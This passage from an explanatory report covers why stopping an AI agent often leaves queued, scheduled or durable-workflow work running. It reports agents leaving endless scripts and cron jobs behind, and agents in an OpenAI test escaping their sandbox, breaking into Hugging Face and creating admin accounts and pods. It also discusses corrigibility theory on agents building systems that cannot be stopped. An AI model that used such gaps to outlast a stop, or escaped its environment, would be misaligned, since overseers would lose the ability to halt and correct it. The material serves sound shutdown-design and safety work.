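Suppose one of the shop's workers takes a customer message at 13:59:50, with a visibility timeout of five minutes, and the owner kills the worker at 14:00:

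- From 13:59:50, other workers can't see the message.
- At 14:00:00 the worker dies without deleting it, and nothing changes in the queue.
- At 14:04:50 the message becomes available again, and any running worker can take it.

The customer could receive the email almost five minutes after the owner thought the sending had stopped. If the worker had sent the email before it died, the customer would receive it twice.

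If the owner killed every worker, the message would stay in the queue until a worker started again. Process managers such as PM2 restart crashed programs automatically, so this might happen without anyone choosing it. Workers also use their own credentials, so revoking the agent's credentials would not stop them.

RabbitMQ, an open-source queue, instead detects when a dead worker's connection closes and puts its unacknowledged messages back in the queue. In the same example, the message could be available again within moments of 14:00, and another worker could send it before the owner had finished killing the rest.

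Queues usually limit how many times a message can fail. When a message reaches the limit, the queue can move it to a *dead-letter queue*, which holds failed messages for inspection. Emptying the original queue does not remove these messages, and they are still pending work because an operator can send them back to it.

### Purging a queue

*Purging* a queue deletes the messages stored in it. Purging the shop's queue would remove most of the 400 customer messages at once. But a purge does not interrupt a worker that has already read a message, and systems differ in what happens to the queue's copy of that message.

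As of 2025, a purge in Amazon SQS also deleted messages that workers had taken but not finished. In the example above, purging at 14:01 would prevent the message from reappearing at 14:04:50. The purge could take up to 60 seconds. During that time, workers could still receive old messages, and the purge could delete new messages as they arrived.

Purging a RabbitMQ queue does not remove messages that workers have received but not yet acknowledged. If the owner purges the queue and then kills the workers, those messages return to the queue. The owner should stop the workers first, let their messages return, and then purge.

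Celery, a system for running background tasks in Python, also requires stopping the workers before purging the queue. Workers collect several tasks in advance, and a purge does not delete those. The collected tasks can include ones due to run hours later, which a worker may hold in memory until then. Stopping all the workers returns these waiting tasks to the queue, where a purge can delete them.

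Celery can also cancel a single task with the `revoke` command, which tells the workers to skip it. By default, this does not interrupt a task that is already running, though an option can kill the process. Each worker keeps its list of revoked tasks in memory. If all the workers restart and were not set to save the list to a file, they lose it and can run a revoked task that is still waiting.

Purging removes every message in the shop's queue, including any from the shop's other software. If the agent's messages had a separate queue, the owner could purge them without affecting order confirmations.

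### Scheduled messages

The shop's announcement is due at 17:00, and the owner can cancel it until shortly before then. The exact cutoff depends on the service.

As of 2025, Slack did not allow a scheduled message to be deleted within 60 seconds of its send time. Deleting a message required its identifier, which Slack returned when the agent scheduled it. If the harness records the identifier, the owner does not have to search for the message in the last few minutes.

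SendGrid, a service that sends email for other companies' software, did not guarantee cancellations made less than ten minutes before the sending time, so the owner would have needed to act by 16:50. The owner could have used the cancel command only if the agent's harness had included a batch identifier when the agent scheduled the email, because SendGrid cancelled scheduled emails by batch. A cancelled email stayed in SendGrid's queue until its sending time, when SendGrid discarded it.

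In Gmail, a user could cancel a scheduled email until Gmail sent it, and the cancelled email became a draft again. Gmail's "Undo" option gave the user another 5 to 30 seconds, depending on their settings. It worked by delaying the sending, so it could not recall an email that had already been sent.

If the shop's agent used SendGrid, stopping it at 14:00 would leave the owner 2 hours and 50 minutes to cancel the announcement. Stopping it at 16:55 would be too late to guarantee cancellation, even though no customer would have received anything yet.

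### Webhooks

The shop's webhook subscription belongs to its account on the sales platform. Stopping the agent, or even deleting its software, leaves the subscription in place, and the platform keeps sending requests.

If the harness is still on and the stop did not block new runs, the next order starts a new session. That session uses the harness's credentials, so it can do whatever the previous one could. If the harness is off, the request fails, but the platform may try again.

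The payment company Stripe, for example, retried failed live deliveries for up to three days as of 2025, with longer gaps between later attempts. Suppose the shop received payment notices through Stripe and the owner switched the harness off at 14:00 on Monday. If somebody switched it back on Wednesday morning, notices from Monday afternoon could still arrive and start new agent sessions. GitHub, which hosts software projects, did not retry failed webhook deliveries automatically, but users could request redelivery.

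If a harness stays on during a stop, it can answer a webhook with an error, and a provider that retries will send the event again later. The harness can also confirm receipt without starting a session. This ends the retries, but the event is lost unless the harness stores it. The owner can review stored events before any agent acts on them.

To end the deliveries, the owner has to delete or disable the subscription at the provider. As of 2025, disabling a Stripe webhook subscription stopped further retries of an event unless the owner re-enabled it before the next retry was due. Deleting a subscription doesn't affect requests that the harness has already accepted and placed in its own queue.

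### Cancel commands compared

Many of these systems need one action to cancel the current run and another to cancel future runs. The table gives the main way to cancel work in each system and what that leaves behind.

| System | What makes it fire | Whose permissions it uses | What cancels it | What the cancellation misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cron | A check every minute | The table's owner, or the account named in the job | Deleting the line | A command already running |
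| systemd timer | A time or a delay | The service's account | Stopping and disabling the timer | A service already running |
| Kubernetes CronJob | A time pattern | The Pods' service account | Suspending it, or deleting it | Suspending misses Jobs already started |
| PM2 | A time pattern | The account set for the program | `pm2 delete` | A saved list that restores the job after a reboot |
| Hermes | A check every 60 seconds, or a call from Chronos | The gateway's account | `hermes cron remove`, for each job | Effects that have already happened |
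| Cloudflare Agents | An alarm | The agent itself | `cancelSchedule` | Startup code that creates the task again |
| EventBridge Scheduler (2025) | A time pattern | A role attached to the schedule | Disabling or deleting the schedule | A target that has already started work |
| Amazon SQS (2025) | A worker asking for messages | The worker | Purging the queue | Messages that a worker has already read |
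| RabbitMQ (2025) | A connected worker | The worker | Stopping the workers, then purging | Messages in a dead-letter queue |
| Celery (2025) | A worker taking a task | The worker | Stopping all workers, then purging | Effects of tasks that had started |
| Slack message (2025) | Its sending time | The app or user that scheduled it | Deleting it by its identifier | Messages due within 60 seconds |
| SendGrid email (2025) | Its sending time | The SendGrid account | Cancelling its batch | No guarantee in the last 10 minutes |
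| Gmail email (2025) | Its sending time | The mailbox's owner | Cancelling it, or "Undo" for up to 30 seconds | Email that has left |
| Stripe webhook (2025) | An event, then retries for up to three days | The program that receives it | Disabling or deleting the subscription | Events that the harness has already accepted |

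## Why do durable workflow engines resume killed work, and what stops them?

The shop's invoice reminder is due on Thursday, three days after the owner stopped the agent. Killing the worker that runs the reminder workflow won't stop the reminder, because the workflow engine has saved the workflow's progress and will give the remaining steps to another worker. The owner has to tell the engine to end the workflow.

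### A five-step workflow whose worker dies

Temporal is a workflow engine that companies can run themselves or rent as a cloud service. Developers write a workflow as ordinary code, which worker processes run. A separate server, the Temporal service, records what has happened.

When the code reaches a wait or an *activity*, a step that acts on the outside world, the worker sends the service a command. The service turns each command into entries in the workflow's *event history*, according to Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Python SDK*. The service stores this history in a database, so the history survives if the service crashes. The history leaves out calculations inside the workflow code because any worker can repeat them.

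Suppose the reminder has five steps:

1. Create the invoice.
2. Email it to the customer.
3. Set a timer for three days.
4. When the timer fires, check whether the customer has paid.
5. If not, send the reminder.

The worker finished step three at 13:30 on Monday, and the owner killed it at 14:00.

| Time | What happens | What the event history gains |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, by 13:30 | The first worker runs steps one to three | The invoice number, the result of the email and a timer due on Thursday at 13:30 |
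| Monday, 14:00 | The owner kills the worker | Nothing |
| Thursday, 13:30 | The service's timer fires, and the service offers the work to any available worker | A note that the timer fired |
| Moments later | A second worker replays steps one to three | No new results for those steps |
| Next | The second worker runs step four | The result of the check: unpaid |
| Next | The second worker runs step five | The result of the reminder, and the end of the workflow |

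The service keeps the timer, so none of the shop's workers needs to be running between Monday and Thursday. If none is running on Thursday either, the workflow stays open until one starts.

The second worker can resume the workflow without any data in memory from Monday. It fetches the event history and runs the workflow code from the first line with the original input. When the code reaches the invoice step, the worker finds that request in the history and returns the recorded invoice number instead of creating another invoice. It handles the email and the timer the same way. The history has no entry for step four, so the worker starts sending real commands again from that step. This process is called *replay*. *Events*, from the French AI company Mistral AI, describes the same method in the company's own workflow product.

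A worker can also die while running the workflow code. Temporal then waits for the task to time out, after 10 seconds by default, and schedules it again. An operator who kills one worker while others are running may therefore delay the workflow by only a few seconds.

The risk is greater when a worker dies in the middle of an activity. If it sends the reminder but dies before reporting the result, the history shows that the step started but not that it finished. The engine can then retry the step, and the customer may receive two reminders, just as a queue can deliver a message twice.

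### Replay depends on predictable code

Replay works only if the code issues the same commands in the same order every time. Temporal gives the example of a daily report whose code draws a random number and waits four hours if the number is 50 or more. The first run draws 84 and starts the timer. The replay draws 14, skips the timer and issues the command for the report, but the history has a timer at that point, so the replay can't continue.

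Developers therefore put unpredictable operations, including calls to a language model, in activities. The history stores the result, and a replay reads it back.

This also limits what an operator can do by changing the code. If the new version removes a step that the history already contains, the replay fails, but by default Temporal treats this as a temporary fault and keeps retrying. The workflow stays stuck until somebody repairs the code, then carries on. Deleting only step five, which the reminder has not reached, would let the workflow end without sending anything, but it could also remove the reminder for every other customer whose workflow uses that code.

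### How a stop enters the record

Durable workflow engines resume killed work because a killed worker stops replying, just as a crashed one does, and the engines are designed to recover from that. To stop the work, the engine itself has to receive and record a stop order, so that the order still applies after any worker has gone.

Temporal has two orders for stopping a workflow, *cancel* and *terminate*. According to Temporal's *Cancellation and termination*, the event history records each order, who gave it and the reason.

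Cancelling a workflow sends it a request to stop. The service adds the request to the workflow's history and schedules a task so the workflow's code can respond. The code can then release resources or notify other systems before it ends, if its developer wrote those steps. Temporal's guide for Python developers compares cancelling to sending a process SIGTERM.

Terminating a workflow closes it immediately. The service schedules no further tasks for it, so the workflow's code isn't notified and runs no clean-up. Temporal recommends termination only for workflows that can't respond to a cancellation.

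A worker has to process a cancellation, so if the owner has already killed the workers, the request stays in the history until somebody starts one. Termination needs no worker. An owner who wants the clean-up to run should therefore cancel the workflow and leave the workers on until it has closed.

### Code that carries on after a cancellation

A cancellation reaches the workflow's code as an error, and the code can catch it and continue. *Workflow Cancellation vs Terminate*, a thread on Temporal's community forum, confirms that both workflows and activities can ignore the request this way. According to *Cancel a Workflow*, Temporal's guide for the Go language, a workflow that received a cancellation request can still end with the status "Complete", for example if it skipped no activities. An operator who sees that status can't assume that the cancellation prevented anything.

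An activity already under way receives a cancellation only when it sends a *heartbeat*, a periodic message to the service that it is still working. If its developer left heartbeats out, the activity runs to the end. If the reminder workflow sent 400 emails in one activity without heartbeats and the owner cancelled after the tenth, the other 390 would still go out. But a *local activity*, which runs in the same worker process as the workflow, can be cancelled without heartbeats.

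Termination doesn't interrupt a running activity either. The server closes the workflow without notifying the workers, so tasks they have already started keep running, according to an answer in *What exactly happens when we do terminate and cancel a workflow?*, also on Temporal's forum. To end those tasks quickly, the operator has to terminate the workflow first and then kill the worker. Killing the worker then doesn't cause a recovery, because the engine has already closed the workflow.

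The *reset* command terminates a workflow but doesn't stop the work, because it starts a new workflow from a chosen point in the old history. The new workflow discards any progress after that point, so if the reminder were reset to a point before step two, it would email the invoice again.

### Pausing a workflow

Temporal also has a pause command, which is still in pre-release. A paused workflow starts no new activities, but activities already running continue, and nothing indicates when the last of them has finished, according to Temporal's *Workflow Pause*.

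Timers keep running during a pause. If the owner paused the reminder workflow on Monday and resumed it on Friday, the three-day timer would already have fired, and the workflow would immediately check the payment and send the reminder. A cancellation requested during the pause takes effect only after somebody resumes the workflow, but a termination takes effect at once.

Each pause covers one workflow. It does not cover workflows that this one has started, or a schedule that starts new ones.

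### Child workflows

A workflow can start others, called its *children*. In Temporal, each child has a setting that decides what happens to it when its parent closes. Temporal's *Parent Close Policy* gives three options:

- *Terminate*, the default, ends the child by force.
- *Request cancel* sends the child a cancellation, which its code can handle or ignore.
- *Abandon* leaves the child running.

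According to a reply in *Parent and child workflow close policy* on the community forum, it doesn't matter why the parent workflow closed. A child set to "abandon" therefore continues whether its parent finished normally or failed.

The policy applies only once the parent has closed. A parent that ignores a cancellation stays open, and its children may too. Cancelling a parent can also cancel a child directly if the developer placed the child inside a *cancellation scope*, a block of code whose contents are cancelled together.

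### Stopping an execution in AWS Step Functions

Step Functions is the workflow engine of Amazon Web Services. Its stop command, *StopExecution*, takes the workflow's identifier and an optional error code and explanation. It has no option to run clean-up steps first, and it doesn't work on Express workflows, one of the two types Step Functions offers.

For Standard workflows, the effect on a step in progress depends on how the step called the other service. AWS's *Discover service integration patterns in Step Functions* describes three ways:

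| How the step calls a service | What the workflow waits for | What stopping the workflow does to the work |
|---|---|---|
| Request response | A reply to the request | AWS describes no attempt to cancel it |
| Run a job | The end of the job | Step Functions tries to cancel the job |
| Wait for a callback | A token that an outside program returns | AWS describes no attempt to cancel it |

Even for jobs, AWS promises only a best-effort attempt at cancellation. The attempt can fail because of a temporary outage, or because the workflow's account has permission to start the job but not to cancel it. The job then keeps running, and the customer may keep paying for it. Step Functions makes the same best-effort attempt to stop a child workflow if the parent started it as a job and is waiting for it.

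Most services don't support the job pattern. Step Functions can call more than 200 AWS services through a general-purpose connection, which offers only the other two patterns. The connection to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's platform for running AI agents, also lacks the job pattern, so stopping a workflow may not stop an agent it has called there.

A worker outside Step Functions can also keep running after the workflow is stopped. In *What happens when I stop an execution in AWS Step Functions*, a question on the programming site Stack Overflow, drpexe reported a test in which stopping the workflow did not affect a running task. The worker detected the stop when its next heartbeat returned an error. drpexe then programmed the worker to cancel its task when it received that error, but a worker without such code could finish the task and fail only when it tried to report the result. This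 is one user's undated test, though it fits AWS's own description.

AWS Lambda's newer durable functions have a stronger stop command. According to AWS's *StopDurableExecution* documentation, the command ends any operations in progress, and nobody can resume the execution afterwards.

### Terminating an orchestration in Azure Durable Functions

Microsoft's Azure Durable Functions engine runs workflows called *orchestrations*. A terminate command joins a queue with the orchestration's other operations, so it does not take effect immediately. According to Microsoft, the operator has to query the orchestration's status to learn when it has ended.

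Terminating a workflow also doesn't stop the activities and child workflows it has started, which run to completion. This can leave a lot of work running, because Microsoft's *Sub-orchestrations* recommends child workflows for running many copies of a process in parallel. In its example, a parent starts one child for each new device. Each child creates an installation package, sends the device a link and waits for the device to confirm the download. If an operator terminated the parent of 50 such children, all 50 would continue, and the operator would have to terminate each one separately.

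The terminate command gives the orchestration's code no chance to clean up. In *Cleanup on termination of durable function*, another Stack Overflow page, McMahon suggests instead programming the orchestration to listen for a custom "terminate" event while it waits for each step, and to clean up when the event arrives. This works only if the developer added it beforehand, and like a Temporal cancellation, it relies on the code to respond.

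The four commands compare as follows:

| Command | Step in progress | Child workflows | Clean-up code | Can the workflow's code carry on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal cancel | Learns of the order if it sends heartbeats | Depends on the code and each child's policy | Runs | Yes |
| Temporal terminate | Continues on its worker | Terminated, unless their policy differs | Does not run | No |
| Step Functions stop | Step Functions tries to cancel jobs it is waiting for | Same, if the parent is waiting for them | No option for it | No |
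| Azure terminate | Runs to completion | Run to completion | None built in | Only until the engine processes the order |

None of these commands is guaranteed to stop a step in progress. After ending a workflow, an operator still has to find out which step it had reached and whether that step took effect.

### Agents whose own loop is a workflow

The shop's agent started the reminder workflow, but its own loop runs in an ordinary harness. If the owner kills the harness, the agent stays stopped unless something else restarts it, while the reminder workflow survives. Developers can now run an agent's loop as a durable workflow too, in which case the engine also resumes the agent.

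OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, can run agents as Temporal workflows through an integration that OpenAI and Temporal released jointly. According to Temporal's *OpenAI Agents SDK integration*, the agent's loop and choice of tools run inside the workflow, and each model call is an activity. The event history therefore contains every model reply, and the agent can continue after its worker restarts.

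Suppose the shop's agent ran this way, and at 13:59 the model's reply contained three refund requests, to be carried out one after another. The worker issues the first refund and records the result, and then the owner kills the worker. A second worker replays the history and issues the other two refunds without calling the model again, because the model's reply is already in the history. If the owner had typed "stop" into the first worker before killing it, and that worker had not passed the message to the engine, the restored agent would have no record of the message.

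In a Temporal demonstration added to OpenAI's code repository in April 2026, a programming agent works inside an isolated environment. Ruhe and Steving (2026), in *Introducing Temporal and agentic sandboxes*, explain that Temporal, rather than the process running the agent, manages the agent's lifecycle. The agent can wait seconds or weeks between messages without using computing power. As with Hermes's hosted scheduler, there may be no running process to find while the agent waits, yet the next message would wake it.

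In the demonstration, a second workflow, the session manager, keeps the list of agents and can start, stop or *fork* them. Forking copies an agent's conversation and files into a new agent. The manager starts each fork as a child with the "abandon" policy, so terminating the manager leaves the forked agents running without the program meant to stop them. The policy is reasonable because a user would not want to lose a session when the manager closes, but an operator who wants to stop everything has to end the agents before the manager.

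Temporal limits the size of a workflow's history, so it advises developers to start a fresh execution before a long agent conversation reaches the limit, and to carry the conversation over. A stop request for the old execution would not affect the new one.

Ruhe and Steving list similar integrations for Pydantic AI, Vercel's AI SDK and Amazon's Strands, all toolkits for building AI applications. Pydantic's *Durable Execution with Temporal* advertises agents that keep their progress through errors and restarts. Several common toolkits therefore offer durable execution, but this does not show how many deployed agents use it.

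### Stopping both the agent and the workflows it started

An agent that runs as a workflow can start other workflows. Whether ending the agent also ends them depends on how it started them. Temporal's parent close policy covers only child workflows. If the agent used a tool to start an independent workflow, the policy does not apply, and the operator has to cancel that workflow by its own identifier.

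Clean-up code can also keep an agent acting after it is cancelled, for example if a developer has programmed it to ask the model for a final summary or to reverse steps it has already taken. An operator who wants no further action needs to terminate the agent rather than cancel it.

### Agents hosted by Anthropic and OpenAI

An agent can be durable without a general-purpose workflow engine. Anthropic's Managed Agents service originally ran the harness, the session's record and the agent's working environment in a single *container*, an isolated package of software. If the container failed, the session was lost. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how Anthropic's engineers separated the three. The session's record is now stored outside the harness, so when a harness crashes, a new one reads the record and resumes from the last event.

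This made the service more reliable, but it also means destroying one part no longer ends the session. If the agent's container dies, the harness reports a failed tool call to Claude, which can decide to retry in a new container.

Agents in this service can also have *workflow runs*, which may stay open while the session is idle. Interrupting the session does not end them, according to Anthropic's *Session operations*. Archiving the session may end an open run or fail with an error. Deleting the session can also fail, and if it succeeds, no event reports that the run has ended. Anthropic advises waiting for the runs to finish or sending the agent a message asking it to stop them. The second option relies on the model to comply, which most of the models in Munirathinam's tests often failed to do.

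Changing or removing a spending cap can also restart work. When a session reaches its cap, its work pauses. The work resumes automatically if somebody removes the cap or sets a new one above what the session has already spent. An administrator who changed the budget for accounting reasons could therefore restart an agent that everyone believed had stopped. According to Anthropic's guide to session events, a run paused by an interrupt stays paused when the budget changes.

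In OpenAI's hosted agents, cancelling the active turn stops the current work but keeps the conversation. Deleting a session is a separate command that removes it from the API. OpenAI warns that physical clean-up may continue after deletion, so a session's absence from the list doesn't prove that everything behind it has shut down.

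## Do agents leave work running, and could they have a reason to?

Some AI agents have left work running after reporting that a task was done. In February 2026, a researcher asked an agent to watch a file, and the agent started two scripts that would never end on their own. Nobody has measured how often this happens in ordinary business use. In theory, an agent designed to accept a stop may still gain nothing by stopping its scheduled jobs too, which is another reason to expect them to keep running.

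### Two endless scripts and a cron job

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week exercise in which twenty AI researchers tried to make a group of agents fail. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program for running a personal AI assistant. Each had its own virtual machine, where it could run any command. They also had email accounts and could talk to people and to each other on Discord, a chat service. Two of them, Ash and Flux, used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

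Each agent had an owner, but other people could also give it instructions. One of these people used four harmless-looking requests to try to trap the agents Ash and Flux in loops that would waste computing power.

| Request | What happened | Work left running |
|---|---|---|
| Ash should check its files for recent changes until nothing had changed | Ash checked for about three minutes and finished | None |
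| Ash should write the time of its last check into a file, then watch whether the file went out of date | Ash started one script to watch the file and another to update it | Two endless scripts |
| Ash should compare notes with Flux | Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second Flux, then ended the conversation after about six minutes | None |
| Ash and Flux should each reply to whatever the other posted | They talked for at least nine days, and Flux scheduled a job to keep checking for Ash's messages | A cron job with no end date |

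After the second request, Ash reported "Setup Complete!" The researcher then asked what would happen if there were ten such files. Ash listed several problems, including that the scripts would be hard to manage or kill later. But it left both scripts running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that the agents turned short tasks into permanent changes on the owner's server. The wording of the requests may explain part of this. Ash finished the first request, which had a stated end point. The second and fourth had none, so a script that runs forever is a literal reading of the researcher's requests. Even so, a careful human assistant would probably have asked how long to keep watching, or told the owner about the scripts.

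The researchers wanted to show that such failures are possible, not to estimate how often they happen, and four requests to two agents are too few to estimate that. They didn't stop Ash to see whether the scripts would keep running. Interrupting the model would probably not have ended the scripts, but shutting down the whole virtual machine would have.

Other findings from the exercise suggest that these agents seldom created lasting work on their own initiative. OpenClaw lets an agent schedule jobs. It also has a *heartbeat*, which wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default so that it can look for something to do. The agents rarely used either feature to pursue a goal independently. Even Ash, which had instructions to act autonomously, usually asked people what to do next. Scheduling was unreliable for part of the exercise, and many jobs never ran, but the agents behaved the same way after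 the researchers fixed it.

If Ash's owner had interrupted only its current reply, the next heartbeat would have woken it within half an hour. Ash could not stop itself either. When another researcher pressed it to leave the chat, it announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it had no way to block incoming messages and answered whenever somebody new addressed it.

### What agents left behind at OpenAI

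In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym on an unreleased research model and on GPT-5.6 Sol, with some safeguards turned off. Agents using these models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not find out until a week later.

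OpenAI stopped the evaluations after an alert on 19 July, but this did not remove what the agents had created. According to OpenAI, responders spent the first hours of 20 July removing more:

- They terminated six pods that the models had created.
- They disabled 311 repositories that agents had used to exchange messages.
- They removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created.

Only the pods could have been doing work at that point, because they can run programs without the agents that created them. An account or a repository does nothing by itself, so it isn't pending work, but a later agent can use it.

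In a similar, earlier case on 19 July, agents using a different model in a separate evaluation run found material that earlier activity had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. This did not require anything to keep running between the two runs, so an operator who checks only for running processes and scheduled jobs would miss some of what lets agents resume.

Some agents also arranged for actions to happen after their own runs ended, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

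The test was unusual because some of its tasks may have been impossible and OpenAI allowed some agents far more computation than its customers can use. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how often a refund agent or a coding assistant leaves work behind. OpenAI describes the agents' actions as a by-product of their attempts to solve the tasks, and what they left behind doesn't show that they were trying to keep running after a stop.

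### Cases from ordinary use

Well-documented cases of business agents whose jobs kept running after the agents stopped are hard to find. The most detailed account is a made-up example in tianpan.co's *The Recurring Task Your Agent Scheduled With Nobody To Inherit* (2026). In it, a user asks an agent for a reminder every Tuesday to check a connection between two systems. The agent creates a cron job, confirms it and ends the session.

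Six months later, the user has moved to another team and the company has retired the connection, but the job still runs every week. It tries to use an access key that no longer works and to post in an archived Slack channel. It also charges a budget that nobody reviews.

In this example, nobody gave a stop order. The agent's session ended normally, and the one person who knew about the job moved on. Because the key has expired, the job can no longer reach the system it was meant to check, which limits the damage. If the key had still worked and the job had changed prices instead of sending reminders, the effects could have been much worse.

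*$10 a day for a switch I thought I turned off*, a post on the developer blog Building in the Open, describes an automated job that kept spending about $10 a day after the developer thought it was off. The off switch existed only in the developer's own copy of the code and had never reached the live system. The bill revealed the problem, and one command then stopped the job. This is a single anecdote about a small sum, and the fault lay in how the developer released the code, but it shows one way an operator can wrongly believe that a job has stopped.

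### Surveys of how organisations retire agents

The closest survey evidence is about whole agents rather than the jobs they start. A survey report from the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a computer security non-profit, found that 21% of respondents had a formal process for decommissioning agents, and 19% were highly confident that they fully retired their agents.

According to the Cloud Security Alliance, 59% of the organisations surveyed had clear documentation of what each agent was for, and 68% reviewed their agents' permissions, about three times the share that had a formal procedure for retiring agents. The survey also found that 82% had agents running that they hadn't known about, and an organisation can't apply a retirement procedure to an agent it doesn't know exists.

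The survey collected 418 online responses from IT and security professionals in January 2026, according to The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*. Token Security, which sells security products for AI agents, commissioned it and would benefit if companies worried about the problem. The answers are also self-reported, and nobody checked the respondents' systems.

These figures don't measure how many jobs agents leave behind. An organisation may delete its agents' schedules carefully without having a formal procedure, and one that has a procedure may still revoke an agent's credentials but forget the scripts it added to cron. The survey found that 65% had experienced an incident involving an agent in the previous year. It grouped the consequences as data exposure, disruption and financial loss, which doesn't show how many incidents involved a forgotten job.

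### No base rate exists

No one has published a figure for how often stopping an agent leaves work running. To produce one, someone would have to record many stops and, after each, check every system the agent could reach for work still running or waiting. Li and colleagues found leftover background processes in coding tools, but their tests covered only a few tools and checked only the local machine.

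Organisations may struggle to count the jobs their agents leave behind, even if they want to. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68% of organisations could not clearly tell an agent's activity from a person's. If a company can't tell whether the agent or the owner added a line to cron, it doesn't know whether to count that job as the agent's.

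The lack of a figure doesn't mean the problem is rare. Nobody has a reason to investigate a leftover job that fails silently or costs a few dollars a month, so the cases that become public are likely to be the expensive or alarming ones.

### The requirement to pass on shutdown

Open-ended requests and poor record-keeping are enough to explain the evidence so far. Research on shutdown addresses the separate question of whether an agent that is good at pursuing its goals would have a reason to make its jobs stoppable.

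*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system *corrigible* if it cooperates when people try to correct it or shut it down. The paper lists several requirements for an agent with a shutdown button: it should pursue its normal goal until somebody presses the button, shut down when they do, and not try to prevent or cause the press.

A further requirement is that the agent create other agents only if those also obey shutdown commands. Soares and colleagues apply this to more than AI models. In their example, an agent starting a construction project writes the software that controls the heavy machinery. If the software doesn't respond to the shutdown button, the machines keep moving after the agent has stopped. A nightly script that an agent adds to cron raises the same problem on a smaller scale.

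### Why a simple combination of goals fails

Soares and colleagues study agents that follow a *utility function*, a rule that scores every possible outcome. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected score, which is the average score of the action's possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is.

Such an agent needs two scores. One rewards its normal work, such as running the shop well. The other applies after somebody presses the button and rewards shutting down safely. The two are hard to balance. If the agent expects a higher score from normal work, it has a reason to prevent the press. If it expects a higher score from shutting down, it has a reason to get somebody to press the button, perhaps by behaving badly.

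*Utility indifference*, a technique that Stuart Armstrong proposed, is meant to remove both reasons. It adds a compensation to the shutdown score so that the agent expects the same total whether or not anybody presses the button. In the version that Soares and colleagues examine, the compensation for an action is:

compensation = expected normal score if nobody presses the button − expected shutdown score if somebody does

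The first part compensates the agent for the normal work it loses by stopping. The second part cancels whatever the agent expects from the shutdown score. The requirement about created systems fails because the agent calculates the compensation separately for each action it considers.

### A job that checks for a stop

Suppose the shop's agent can schedule the nightly price update in two ways. Before changing any price, one version checks whether the owner has stopped the agent. Writing and running the check takes a little extra effort, so this version has a normal score of 99. The other has no check and scores 100.

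If the owner presses stop, the version with the check does nothing further and gets a shutdown score of 0. The version without it keeps changing prices, so the designers score that outcome −1,000.

| | Job with the check | Job without the check |
|---|---|---|
| Normal score, if nobody presses stop | 99 | 100 |
| Shutdown score, if the owner presses stop | 0 | −1,000 |
| Compensation | 99 − 0 = 99 | 100 − (−1,000) = 1,100 |
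| Total if the owner presses stop | 0 + 99 = 99 | −1,000 + 1,100 = 100 |

With the compensation, the job without the check scores 100 whether or not the owner presses stop, and the job with the check scores 99, so the agent chooses the job that can't be stopped. The designers' penalty of 1,000 has no effect because the compensation rises by the same amount. The agent would make the same choice if the penalty were a million, or if the check lowered the score by 0.01 instead of 1. Soares and colleagues prove in general that an agent with this compensation won't accept any loss in its normal score, however small, to make the systems it builds obey a stop.

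With either job, this agent expects the same total whether or not the owner presses the button, so it has no reason to interfere and shuts down when the button is pressed. Someone who tested it only by pressing the button and watching the agent would find nothing wrong, and the owner would discover the problem when the prices changed at 02:00.

Without the compensation, the agent would choose the safer job, the one with the check. If it saw a 10% chance of being stopped, it would expect 0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 0 = 89.1 from that job and 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−1,000) = −10 from the other. But once it had scheduled the safer job, it would expect 99 if nobody pressed the button and 0 if somebody did, so it would have a reason to prevent anyone from pressing it.

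A fixed bonus would solve both problems only while the agent's normal score stayed the same. If the designers added 99 points to the shutdown score whichever job the agent chose, and the agent expected 99 from normal work, it would pick the job with the check and be indifferent to the button. If sales rose and it came to expect 150 from normal work, it would again have a reason to avoid being stopped. Soares and colleagues make the same point with an agent that wins the lottery. The bonus has to change with the agent's prospects, but a bonus that does so for every action also cancels the penalty for unstoppable jobs.

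### The same flaw inside the agent

An agent may also be able to change its own code. Arbital's online article *Utility indifference* explains how Armstrong's first proposal fails in that case. If the agent removed its shutdown function and somebody then pressed the button, the outcome would be terrible, but the agent expects a larger compensation for that outcome, so it has no reason to keep the function. Soares and colleagues note that another version by Armstrong avoids the failure involving systems the agent creates, but leads agents to act as if they held false beliefs and to take bad gambles.

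Soares and colleagues consider penalties an unsatisfactory way to keep an agent from building things that can't be stopped, because the agent would still gain from the forbidden result and would look for a version that the penalty didn't cover. They compare the approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. For example, if the designers penalised cron jobs that lack a check, the agent might use a webhook instead.

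Part of the difficulty comes from the requirements. An agent that does exactly what is best for its normal goal until the button is pressed will always choose the job that uses fewer resources, so building in the check means giving up something on that goal. Soares and colleagues leave open how much the agent should give up. They warn against requiring it to preserve shutdown no matter what, because it might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

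They also leave open what shutting down should mean for work under way. An agent that has started constructing a building could endanger people nearby if it released all its machinery at once, but taking the building apart would require it to stay active for hours or days.

### Later proposals

Another approach gives the agent a reason to obey by making it uncertain about what people want. An agent that is trying to learn and do what its owner wants can infer from an order to stop that carrying on would be a mistake. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) finds that this argument depends on such an agent having an accurate range of possible goals to choose from. If the designers get this range wrong, the agent may ignore the order. In some of the paper's examples, it also has no incentive to make its sub-agents obey.

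*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) presents a design meant to meet all the requirements, including the one about sub-agents. It relies on three formal conditions, some physical design measures, and an environment in which the agent can avoid triggering a penalty. The penalty can make the agent behave slightly differently before any stop than if it pursued only its normal goal. The design therefore slightly relaxes the requirement that conflicts with passing shutdown on to sub-agents. In the shop, this would be like an agent accepting 99 points instead of 100.

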